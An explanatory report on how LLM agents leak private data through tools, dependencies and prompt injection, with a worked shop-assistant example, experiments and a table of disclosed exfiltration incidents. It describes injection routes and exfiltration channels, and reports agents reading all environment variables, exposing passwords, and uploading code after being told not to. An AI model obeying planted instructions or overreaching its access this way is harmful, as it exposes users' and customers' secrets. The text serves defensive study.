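# How LLM agents leak data through their tools and software dependencies

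## What an agent holds and what counts as a leak

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email on its own. An LLM agent combines the model with a second program that runs it in a loop, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results to it. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and search internal documents. Most of this work requires private data, such as customer records, source code or passwords. The agent can usually also connect to systems outside the company, and it runs on software from many suppliers, so private data can leak by several routes.

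### One task, step by step

Suppose a clerk at a small furniture shop asks the shop's assistant, an LLM agent, to answer the latest email from a customer, Mrs Lind, who wants to know when her table will arrive. The assistant has three tools, which are functions it can call. One reads the mailbox, one looks up records in the shop's private customer database, and one sends email.

The agent program first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step, and sends it to the model. At this point the context contains the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the assistant), descriptions of the three tools, and the clerk's message. Unless the shop runs a model on its own hardware, the text goes over the internet to a model provider, which can read it.

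To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and supplies its parameters. The agent program intercepts that text, performs the action and returns the result to the model as further input (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024, *Whispers in the Machine*). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The program appends each tool output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

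The model runs four times for Mrs Lind's table. The first three runs output requests to fetch the email, fetch her database record and send a reply. The fourth outputs a message to the clerk that the job is done. The record contains the delivery date. It also contains her home address, her phone number and a note about a disputed payment, none of which the reply needs.

Bolin writes that Codex makes every request self-contained, so each query includes the whole history so far. If the shop's assistant works the same way, the provider receives the note about the payment with the third query, with the fourth, and again whenever the clerk continues the conversation, until the program shortens the history to save space.

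How long a provider keeps such text depends on the contract. Under the *Data usage* terms for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the standard period for commercial customers is 30 days. For consumers it is five years if they allow Anthropic to train on their data and 30 days if they don't. Some business customers can arrange for no retention, though Anthropic may still keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if it flags the session for a policy violation.

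The tools receive much less. The email tool gets an address and the text of the reply, and the database tool gets a query. Neither needs the rest of the conversation.

The agent program, by contrast, handles everything, and it rarely has a single author. Its developers build on packages, which are bundles of code written by other people. Each package is a dependency, as is any other outside component the system runs on or loads, such as an extension, a plugin or model weights. Packages commonly run in the same process as the agent program, with the same permissions. Node.js is a widely used system for running JavaScript, and according to its *Security Best Practices*, any package can use the network and the file system and so "can send any data anywhere". A package that only formats dates has the same access as the code that queries the customer database. Anthropic's documentation for Claude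 Code gives some idea of what that access includes, warning that a snapshot of the program's memory contains the full conversation and any credentials the process held.

All of this runs on a host machine, with its operating system and whoever administers it. Node.js' *Security* policy lists both the operating system and installed packages among the things the project trusts. A malicious package therefore does not count as a vulnerability in Node.js, and protection against one has to come from somewhere else.

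### Where tools and skills come from

The shop probably did not write its own tools. Many agents get theirs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents in this format, running on the user's machine or someone else's. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate pieces of software before MCP appeared in November 2024.

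In the Model Context Protocol's published architecture, the agent program keeps the full conversation and sends each server only the information it needs. Servers are not supposed to read the conversation or see into one another. However, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, and it leaves consent, access control and data protection to developers. Whether a server receives only what it needs therefore depends on the agent program.

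The risk also depends on where the server runs. A server on the user's machine may run with the user's own access to the system, and the agent program's restrictions may not cover it. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network destinations a program can reach, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers fall outside the sandbox and must supply their own safeguards. A remote server cannot read the user's disk in this way, but its operator can change what it does at any time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a customer can read a local tool's code and lock it to one version, whereas a hosted tool may behave differently the day after the customer approves it.

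A skill is an installable bundle of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The shop might install one for handling refunds. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how skills load. At startup, the agent program places every skill's name and description in the system prompt. When a skill looks relevant, the model reads its main instruction file into the context, then opens other files only as the task requires. The model can also run a bundled script without reading it. The script's code then never enters the context, so the model can judge what the script does only from the skill's own description.

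Li and colleagues compare MCP servers and skills with an earlier mechanism, the plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT until April 2024.

| | Where the code runs | What the model works from | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | The plugin maker's servers | A fixed list of operations | Mandatory |
| MCP servers | The user's machine or a remote one | Structured descriptions of tools | Not mandatory |
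| Skills | The user's machine or a sandbox, depending on the agent | Instructions in ordinary language | Not mandatory in the major marketplaces |

Each newer mechanism lets authors express more with fewer constraints. The same skill can run inside a sandbox on one product and with all of the user's privileges on another, so a general claim that skills are safe or unsafe is of little use unless it names the product. Li and colleagues add that the format has no binding way for a skill to declare what it needs. Without one, neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given sandbox is restrictive enough.

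### Instructions and data in one text

When the model drafts the reply to Mrs Lind, its context holds the shop's standing instructions, the clerk's request, the customer's email and the database record, one after another. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) call this context flattening, meaning that text from outsiders appears beside text from the user, and the model has limited ability to give them different levels of authority.

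Agent programs label the parts of the text they send to a model. Codex marks each item with a role, and the system's and developer's messages rank above the user's. But the labels are also part of the text. Evertz and colleagues write that training encourages a model to give the higher-ranking parts priority, and that no hard boundary enforces it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. Attackers once slipped commands into database queries by typing them into web forms. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate so that the database engine never treats it as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far.

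Prompt injection exploits this. It is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Evertz and colleagues tested it on a setup much like the shop's, giving two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models access to a cloud drive containing a password and a mailbox containing an email with hidden instructions. When asked to summarise the latest email, the models fetched the password and sent it to the attacker in 99% of 200 attempts. Newer models resist much better. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark by the company Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a 5–6% success rate is still too high for a mailbox that anyone can write to as often as they like.

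Security engineers have long called a program in the model's position a confused deputy, meaning a program with authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that could write to a protected folder. When a user named the company's billing file as the destination for some output, the compiler overwrote it. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit what a tricked model can do rather than count on a fix.

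### What counts as a leak

The classic definition of a leak comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program leaks if it passes the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson added that the customer will generally see no sign of a leak, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence.

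The definition of a leak has to be wider for agents, because the data may go to someone who supplied none of the software and only wrote an email. A leak is any event that makes private data readable by a person or organisation not entitled to it. Exfiltration is a leak in which someone deliberately moves the data to such a party, but many leaks are accidental.

Everything then turns on who is entitled. Mrs Lind's address may go to the delivery firm and not to a furniture blog. Evertz and colleagues give the example of a social security number, which is proper to share with a tax authority and sensitive in the hands of an online shop. They add that people and models often judge such cases differently. For their measurements they avoided the problem by planting a secret string *s* that the agent had orders to protect. They write an interaction as a transcript,

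τ = (system prompt, user request, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ),

where each aᵢ is either a tool call with its output or a message from the model. A leak occurs if *s* appears inside some aᵢ that the attacker can observe. This is easy to check, at a price. A model that paraphrases a secret gives it away without repeating the string, so the definition sets a lower bound.

In network traffic, authorised sharing can look just like a leak. The shop sends customer records to its model provider with every query, under a contract that allows it. Claude Code's page-fetching tool sends the name of each website to Anthropic before opening it, to check it against a list of unsafe sites. Anthropic documents this check and offers a way to turn it off. Whether either transfer is a leak depends on what the shop agreed to and what it promised its customers.

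Models can memorise passages from their training text and later reproduce them, which is a separate problem from leaks by agents. Lan and colleagues point out that research on privacy in language models has mostly studied this problem, by inspecting what models write. The memorised data comes from the model's weights and would come out even if the agent had no tools or database. An agent leaks data that it reads while working, and it may do so even when all the text it shows its user is harmless.

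### Leaks through the model's actions and leaks through code

In a leak through the model's actions, the model makes the call that sends the data out. It might address an email to the wrong person or follow an injected instruction. In a leak through code, a program running alongside the model reads the data and sends it out, with no decision by the model. Either a malicious package or a carelessly written one can do this. Both kinds of leak need an outbound channel, meaning any action whose effect someone outside can observe.

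Which defences can help depends on whether data leaks through the model's actions or through the code of a dependency. An outsider who wants to cause a leak through the model's actions has to get text into the context, which is why untrusted content is part of what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", along with private data and an outbound channel. A model that resists injection, or a check on its tool calls, may stop such an attack. Neither stops a package that reads the database record from memory. That leak does not appear in the transcript, so the definition Evertz and colleagues use does not cover it. Conversely, Anthropic observes that auditing a tool's code addresses the risk from the code but not prompt injection, because a tool that passes every check can still return a document containing malicious instructions.

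Some leaks involve both the model and other code. If the model runs a skill's script to fill in a refund form and the script also secretly sends the form elsewhere, the leak is through code, because the model started the script but did not instruct it to send the form. If the skill's instructions lead the model to email the form to a stranger, the leak is through the model's actions.

Three invented cases from the shop test the definitions.

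**A secret read but never sent.** The clerk asks why card payments are failing. The agent opens a settings file that contains the shop's password for the payment service and reports a typing error elsewhere in the file. This is not a leak, provided the shop's contract covers what the model provider receives, because nobody without a right to the password can read it. But the password now exists in more places. Claude Code, for instance, writes whatever passes through a tool to an unencrypted transcript on disk, which it keeps for 30 days by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, file permissions are the transcript's only protection.

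**A secret sent to the right person, with an unseen copy to another.** Mrs Lind is authorised to receive the email with her delivery date and address, but a stranger receives it too, and that second copy is a leak regardless of what the clerk saw on the screen. The kind of leak depends on where the second address came from. If the model put it in the tool call, perhaps because an earlier email contained an instruction to do so, the leak came through the model's actions. The transcript then contains the address, but someone still has to notice it, because the call looks like any other successful email. If the email tool's own code added the address afterwards, the leak came through code. The model's call then lists only Mrs Lind's address, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject it.

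**A secret can leak through a log.** The agent program copies every tool output into a debugging log, in a folder that all staff and two outside contractors can open. Mrs Lind's disputed payment has leaked as soon as it is written there, even if nobody has looked yet. This is a leak through code, because the logging routine ran without any decision by the model, and it is not exfiltration, because nobody meant to take anything. If the model had pasted the record into a shared folder itself, the leak would have come through its actions. David C advises organisations to log enough to spot an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output, so turning off the log is not an obvious remedy. A log that complete is a second copy of the customer database, and the shop has to restrict it to the people who are allowed to open the database.

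## What tool outputs bring into the context

The shop's assistant needed only one date to answer Mrs Lind. The database tool returned her whole record, including the note about the disputed payment. The email tool returned whatever she had written, and would also have returned whatever a thief had written.

Tool outputs can put private data that the task does not require into the context, and they can also expose the model to an outsider's instructions. These problems need separate fixes. For example, a shop that filters its email may still send customers' unneeded phone numbers to the model provider. Trimming its database results can keep those numbers out of the context, but the shop would still have to deal with hostile emails.

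### Data the task did not need

Tools tend to return data in whatever unit is easiest to fetch. A file reader returns the whole file, and a database lookup returns the whole row. This matters less in ordinary software, where the programmer's code picks out one field and discards the rest. An agent program usually puts the whole output in the context, and the model can use any of it in a later tool call.

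*AgentRaft* (2026) uses the term data over-exposure for cases where the model fetches raw data with one tool, then passes more of it to a second tool than the user intended. This can happen without an attacker. For example, the assistant might copy the delivery firm on its reply to Mrs Lind and mention the disputed payment only because the note was in its context.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) measured how often models include sensitive details in tool calls that the task does not need. The researchers wrote 20 realistic tasks for everyday tools such as email, calendars and maps, and marked which details each task needed. Under the default prompt, 81–88% of tool calls contained at least one unnecessary sensitive detail. A prompt about privacy lowered the rate, but it was still more than a third for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had the best result. Twenty tasks is a small sample and GPT-4o is an old model,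 so the figures are a poor guide to the rate today.

Passwords and access keys are the most damaging things to collect by accident. Programs need them to log in to other systems, and developers usually supply them in a configuration file or in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, conventional security advice favours environment variables because they stay in memory rather than on disk. Agents undermine that advice because the commands they run can print these values. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that if Claude runs such a command, the value enters the plaintext transcript. One short command prints every variable, and programmers often use it to find out why something will not start.

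A coding agent appears to have done much the same in a case reported in November 2026. During a routine code review, it could not find its configuration file, so it read all the variables on the PC and exposed live passwords. No hostile text was involved. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agent's output included an admission that it had leaked passwords for production systems and HR tokens after repeatedly reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. The repetition is unsurprising because a new session normally starts with a new context, which lacks warnings from earlier sessions unless something saved them.

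The details call for caution because the agent's "confession" is model output, which is weaker evidence than a log of its commands. TechRadar also tagged the story with NordLayer AI Scout, a commercial product that Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026) had covered a month earlier. A company that sells monitoring software benefits from alarming cases. Whether this was a leak in the sense used here depends on who could read the ten sessions, but the safe response either way is to replace every password involved.

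Experiments for *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which compared four coding agents, provide independent evidence of this behaviour. The test program had left API keys, the passwords that programs use to access another company's service, for four AI vendors in every agent's environment. In one run, the agent OpenCode listed its environment and printed all four keys. Tool outputs go to the model provider with the next query, so at least three of the keys presumably reached a company that had not issued them.

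### How long the data stays

An agent with a password in its context sends it again with later queries, and copies also accumulate elsewhere. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 146 test tasks for leaks that occur even when the model correctly removes credentials from its visible reply. The same credentials may remain in the parameters of a tool call, in the agent program's unredacted log of those calls, or in the agent's persistent memory, which holds notes for later sessions.

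Secrets in an agent's commands can end up in public files. Claude Code asks permission before it runs most commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in a settings file inside the project. Sometimes the rule is the exact command, including any password in it. *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file in public GitHub projects. About 1.1% of them, 1,122 copies, contained at least one secret. Together they held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords.

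To help keep the file private, Claude Code sets the version-control program Git to ignore it on the user's computer. That setting is not copied with the project, and it has no effect on a file that someone has already added to Git. In half of the affected projects, the secret had been public for at least 217 days. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, though one company confirmed that its key had been live.

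Deleting the file does not solve the problem, because Git keeps old versions and other users may have copied the project. Apiiro advises developers to change every password and key the file has ever held, and only then to clean up. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,160 further secrets in project histories, a settings file that teams share, and agent transcripts that people had stored with their code.

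Stored sessions can also cause harm long after the work is finished. In *An update on our recent security incident* (November 2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that it had shared records of agent sessions, mostly from 2025, with Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. An attacker obtained the access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied the records. A small number contained unredacted credentials, which the attacker used to reach some of Cursor's internal tools. On October 29, the attacker used another stolen credential to plant a malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace.

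Cursor says that less than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials in the records. It deactivated the key, cut off the vendor's access to its data, replaced every exposed credential it found and extended its scanning for secrets. The attacker needed only a few unredacted credentials from an archive of old sessions to reach Cursor's current systems.

### Hostile text through a trusted connector

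Vetting a connector covers its code but not the text it later fetches. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks and then loads a poisoned README into the context. A README is a software project's introductory file, and an agent often opens it early because it explains what the project does and how to install it. The project's owner writes the README, but many open projects also accept changes from strangers.

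Suppose the shop's web developer asks an agent whether a free calendar package would suit the shop's website. The agent calls the GitHub connector, which returns the package's README exactly as its owner published it. If the README contains instructions written for the model, they enter the context with the developer's request, and the model may follow them using any other tool the agent has. The connector has worked correctly, but as Anthropic notes, "An audited connector isn't the same as audited data."

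The same applies to emails, calendar invitations, support tickets and search results. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned output has led an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call, which may leave little to investigate. If hostile text gets into the agent's memory or another file that the agent loads at startup, it returns in every later session. Some systems have a second agent read risky pages and report back to the main one. This can keep raw text out of the main context, but Anthropic warns that it gives attackers a new way to attack if the main agent trusts the report more than it would have trusted the page.

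### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan and colleagues at eBay tested a case in which the user neither requests nor sees the hostile text. Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any web page whose address appears in a conversation. The preview includes the page's title and a description that people rarely see. In the experiment, the agent program added this text to a context that had contained secrets from the start.

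The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that is small enough to run locally. The user always asked it to summarise a page. The researchers put instructions in one of four places (title, description, body or link text), used two ways of delivering the page and two ways of sending the data, and ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. Their server recorded every request that reached the attacker's address, so they could count leaks from network traffic without interpreting the model's output.

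The agent leaked data in 423 of the 480 attack runs (88.1%). The paper's headline figure of about 89% matches the runs in which the page's address redirected to another one. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's address. The agent's final reply was harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so checking that reply would have missed them. Inspecting requests one at a time missed data that was split across several requests.

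The researchers then compared defences on one combination that had succeeded every time, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Where it acts | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | Prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around outside text | Prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | Prompt | 56.7% | 56.7% |
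| Allowlist of permitted sites | Network | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | Network | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for sensitive keywords | Content of the request | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | Content of the request | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | All | 0% | 0% |

Warning the model to ignore instructions in web pages reduced the leaks by a third. Marking the outside text made no difference on its own. The warning alone and the warning with markers differed by three runs out of 30, which could easily be chance. The allowlist blocked every attempt, because it acts after the model has written its request and does not depend on the model's judgement.

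The results for the other filters are harder to interpret. The filter for suspicious addresses looked for features that the test's own attack address had. The content filters also act after the model has written a request, so they should not change how often it tries, yet attempts fell to 23.3% with one and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings while such monitoring is active, but the setup they describe gave the model no information about the filter. The experiment did not test the filter with zero attempts, since there was nothing for it to block.

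This test shows that a model can send out secrets while writing a harmless summary, so the final reply is not reliable evidence of safety. The allowlist result should also hold for other models, because the allowlist blocks a connection regardless of which model requests it. Attackers may still get data out through permitted sites, a route this test deliberately excluded.

The 88% should not be applied to current products, because Lan and colleagues describe their setup as favourable to the attacker. The system prompt contained little beyond the format for tool calls, and the secrets were already in the context, so the agent did not have to find them. The researchers argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but they tested only one model. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that more capable models leaked less on a fixed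 set of attacks, but that rewording the requests made most of the models leak again.

### More agents and newer models

Evertz and colleagues made the agent fetch the secret itself, which is closer to how agents work in practice. The current version of their 2024 study covers ten agents, built on models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Each agent had tools for email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. The researchers placed the secret in one tool and the attacker's text in the same tool or another, which produced 20 scenarios. They tried 14 types of attack.

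Every agent leaked the secret to at least one type of attack. Five defences, including filters and markers around untrusted text, cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7. Even with these defences, the most vulnerable agent, which ran on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, leaked the secret in about 24% of attempts. The smallest models often looked safer only because they struggled to use the tools.

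Another test compared leakage when the secret was in the model's system prompt with leakage when the model had to fetch it through a single tool. Using the tool raised leakage from 14.6% to 20.3% for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and from 22.4% to 63.0% for the larger one. Evertz and colleagues suspect that developers train models for safety and for tool use separately, which leaves gaps in safety when models use tools. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison is still a good reason to test a model with its tools attached.

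*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a large public competition that tested stronger models. In it, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, across 41 scenarios involving tools, coding and control of a computer. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

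These rates are far below those for the small open models, although the tests differ. They also cover more than leaks, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes data destruction and unwanted payments among the scenarios, as well as the theft of private data. The competition averaged about 21,000 attempts per model, so even a rate of 0.5% means roughly 100 successes. The Beam report lists further rounds through August 2026, so these figures are several rounds old.

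Two other studies looked at private data. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) attacked systems in which several agents share work on a database. Every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to at least one attack, and some leaked data even when the attacker knew nothing about how the database was organised. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) counted the emails that agents addressed to an attacker. Four Gemini models sent none in 40 runs when there was no hostile document. When there was one, the leak rate ranged from one run in ten to all ten, depending on the model. Some other models in the study resisted the attack.

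### Reducing exposure at the source

The simplest measure is to fetch less. The shop could replace its general database lookup with a tool that takes an order number and returns a delivery date. Mrs Lind's phone number would then never enter the context, so it could not leak from there through an accident or an attack. But someone has to predict what each task will need. A clerk who next asks about the disputed payment needs a different tool, and after a few such requests the developer will be tempted to bring back the general one. Prediction is harder for coding agents, which may need to read almost any file in a project.

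*ToolMinimize* proposes a program between the model and its tools that rewrites each call to remove unnecessary personal details. This can protect data sent to a tool, including one that someone else operates. It does not protect data from earlier tool outputs that is already in the context or has already been sent to the model provider.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes a written instruction not to read secrets as "a preference, not enforcement". It recommends blocking access to files that contain secrets in the program's settings, then asking Claude to read one to confirm that the attempt fails.

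Redaction replaces a secret with a placeholder before the model can see it. Claude Code has one setting that gives commands a placeholder instead of the real secret, and another that removes credentials from the environment of every program it starts. The second setting recognises a credential by its name or the format of its value, so it misses a secret if neither is recognisable. It does not cover files, and it deliberately leaves GitHub tokens in place. Even with redaction, an agent that has to log in to a database needs something that can supply the real password. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) identifies a need for research on systems in which agents never hold long-lived secrets.

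Restricting the agent's account also helps, but to limit leaks, the shop has to restrict which records and fields the account can open. Anthropic writes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change live data. Read-only access prevents damage to the records, but the agent can still read all of them and may leak what it reads.

Many tools make it difficult to limit an agent's access. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% require credentials. About 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password. Fixed keys can also limit access if the service allows it and the user sets the limits. In the incidents that *Agent Authenticator* reviews, credentials typically allowed far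 more than the task required and stayed valid for far longer.

The remaining option is to scan tool outputs before they reach the model. In Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the programs that relay tool calls can use a small, fast model to inspect the results for hostile instructions. The inspection adds delay and will miss some attacks, but Anthropic accepts this because there is so little to find in the logs afterwards.

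Scanners for secrets usually look for known formats. NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys* describes one that checks for 14 patterns before an agent writes to its memory files, and blocks the write if it finds a match. This works for keys with a distinctive format but is much less useful for passwords, which can look like anything. Apiiro had the same difficulty in its search of GitHub, and counted a password only when it appeared beside the address of a public server.

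The scanner's position also matters, because one that checks the memory files leaves the secret in the context, and the model provider has already received it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* similarly notes that tools that scan stored code can miss secrets an agent leaks through temporary, unsaved output. The same review finds a lack of benchmarks that measure such leaks under realistic development conditions, so companies have little data on how much each of these measures would help.

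## How data leaves through the agent's own actions

An agent that has read Mrs Lind's record can leak it only through an outbound channel, meaning an action that an outsider can observe. Even opening a web page counts, because the page's owner can see which address the agent requested. The blogger dyb writes in *The Read-Only Lie* that an outsider may also learn something from the timing and order of an agent's requests, and from which tools it calls and how often. Most public reports involve simpler channels.

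### Kinds of outbound channel

A web address can carry data as well as name a destination. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses their visitors request. If an attacker gets a model to request an address on their site that contains a customer's phone number, the number appears in the attacker's log, even if the page is blank.

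Displaying a remote image has the same effect, except that the user's own software makes the request. Many chat and email programs automatically fetch images from the addresses in a text. The model may not call a tool, in which case a check on tool calls won't catch the leak. Product makers therefore restrict which sites their apps can load images from, but a safeguard also has to act before the app requests the image. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* describes a case in which one safeguard took effect only after Copilot had finished its answer, by which time the browser had already requested the image.

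The search company receives whatever an agent puts in a search query. In version 3.0 of the note-taking product Notion, the query could also reach other websites, because the search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a check called Safe Url, which covers both searches and page visits in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. When the check detects that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request.

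Messages are the most obvious channel. *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide from the security company PromptArmor, lists emails, chat posts and calendar invitations among the outputs that can leak data.

An agent can also leak data by writing it somewhere that other people can read. The PromptArmor guide warns that an agent reorganising files may move sensitive ones into folders with looser permissions. The shop's assistant would leak data this way if it put the note about Mrs Lind's payment in a calendar shared with the delivery firm. The help page for OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a restrictive setting for ChatGPT, advises administrators to leave write actions off, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the effect.

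Security researchers demonstrated every leak in the table. Most entries come from Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running catalogue of such reports.

| Product and date of report | Data exposed | Outbound channel | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notion 3.0, September 2025 | Client names and revenue | Search query | Willison proposed barring web addresses from searches |
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Email addresses of sales leads | Remote image | Salesforce corrected its list of permitted image sources and restricted the links its agent can produce |
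| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Cloud credentials and source code | Visit by a browser agent | Google listed the problem as a known issue it was working to fix |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | Contents of dozens of emails | Remote image | Superhuman issued a fix |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Download links for files | Remote image in a message to the user | PromptArmor advised companies to block downloads of sensitive files |
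| Claude chat, July 2026 | Name, home city and employer | Choice among links | Anthropic stopped Claude from following links in fetched pages |

In the Salesforce, Antigravity and Superhuman cases, the data went to a site that the product's own allowlist permitted.

### Copilot Cowork and the user's own inbox

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft 365 agent that works with its user's permissions, so it can read nearly everything the user can. It can also send emails and Teams messages. Microsoft stated in its documentation that the agent asks for permission before sending either. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported in May 2026 that the agent sent messages addressed to its own user without approval, and that users had no setting to change this.

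The exception for messages to oneself can still allow data to leak, even though these messages have no outside recipient. Such a message can contain a remote image, which Outlook or Teams requests from an outside server when the user opens the message. The data leaves with that request, after the agent has finished its work, and a check on the recipient's address would not catch it.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the hostile instructions were in a skill the user had found online and uploaded. The attack leaked download links for the user's files, which included financial and personal information. Anyone with such a link can download the file without logging in, so leaking a short link exposed a whole document. Copilot Cowork's activity view did not show the user what the message contained.

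The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor also confirmed that it worked with Claude Opus 4.7, which exposed more documents than the automatically selected model because it searched more thoroughly. Five trials by a company that sells security monitoring cannot establish a success rate, but they show that the channel existed. Opus 4.7 had resisted nearly all one-off attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark, so a good benchmark average does not rule out a leak like this one. One likely reason the attack still worked is that the instructions came from a skill, which an agent loads in order to follow it.

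PromptArmor attributed the problem to the product's design rather than a specific bug, and mentioned no fix from Microsoft in its disclosure. It advised companies to remove excessive file permissions and block downloads from sensitive sites. Blocking downloads prevents the agent from obtaining the links, but employees can then open those files only in a browser and cannot print them. Another remedy would be to stop Outlook and Teams from loading remote images in messages that an agent wrote.

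### The lethal trifecta argument

Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* argues that thefts of this kind share three conditions. The argument has four steps:

1. To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an outbound channel.
2. Each condition is necessary. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker's instructions never reach the model, and without an outbound channel the data never reaches the attacker.
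3. Removing any one of the three therefore stops the theft, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads.
4. The outbound channel is usually the cheapest of the three to remove.

The three conditions make theft possible but do not guarantee it, because the model may refuse. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail for this reason. Willison argues that a defence should not depend on refusals, because if one attack in a hundred works, an attacker will find it.

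OpenAI's own evidence supports some of that caution. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack that read like an ordinary office email and worked half the time in testing. It argues that filters usually miss such texts because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so it caps the refunds.

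The fourth step depends on what the agent is for. Agents often exist to work with private data, and untrusted content is hard to keep out. When researchers showed in August 2025 that a customer's support ticket could lead Cursor's agent to leak credentials, Cursor advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. Willison thought this difficult because attackers can get text to a model in so many ways. Microsoft (2026) is introducing a setting that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing emails from outside the company. The preview was due in June 2026 and general release a year later. The setting would barely affect an office that uses Copilot for internal reports, but it would stop the shop's assistant from reading Mrs Lind's email.

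The outbound channel is usually the easiest part to remove, but the shop's assistant needs it to send replies, and the person who receives each reply is the same outsider who wrote the email. The shop would do better to restrict the private data, using the narrow delivery-date tool and limiting it to that customer's own orders.

### Leaks that the argument does not cover

An agent can leak data by accident, without reading any untrusted content. For example, it might mention a disputed payment in a reply that is copied to a delivery firm. Blocking hostile emails would not prevent this kind of leak, but limiting recipients might.

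Hackaday's *This Week In Security* reports a larger case with no injected instruction. The Grok coding agent uploaded the entire codebase it was working on to its maker, xAI, along with the project's history, which can include deleted secrets. When told not to upload any files, the agent replied "OK", but the upload still went ahead. This suggests that the agent program sent the files regardless of the model's output, which would make this a leak through code. An agent that runs on a hosted model needs a connection to its provider, so users cannot remove that channel entirely.

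A deceived user may supply the hostile text by pasting instructions from a forum or uploading a skill like the one in the Copilot Cowork demonstration. The text is untrusted regardless of who supplies it, so the argument still holds. But the text bypasses filters on incoming emails and web pages, and the agent program labels it as coming from the user. Closing the outbound channel still works unless the attacker can persuade the user to reopen it. A warning that the user can dismiss is weaker protection, and OpenAI notes that frequent warnings can train people to click through them.

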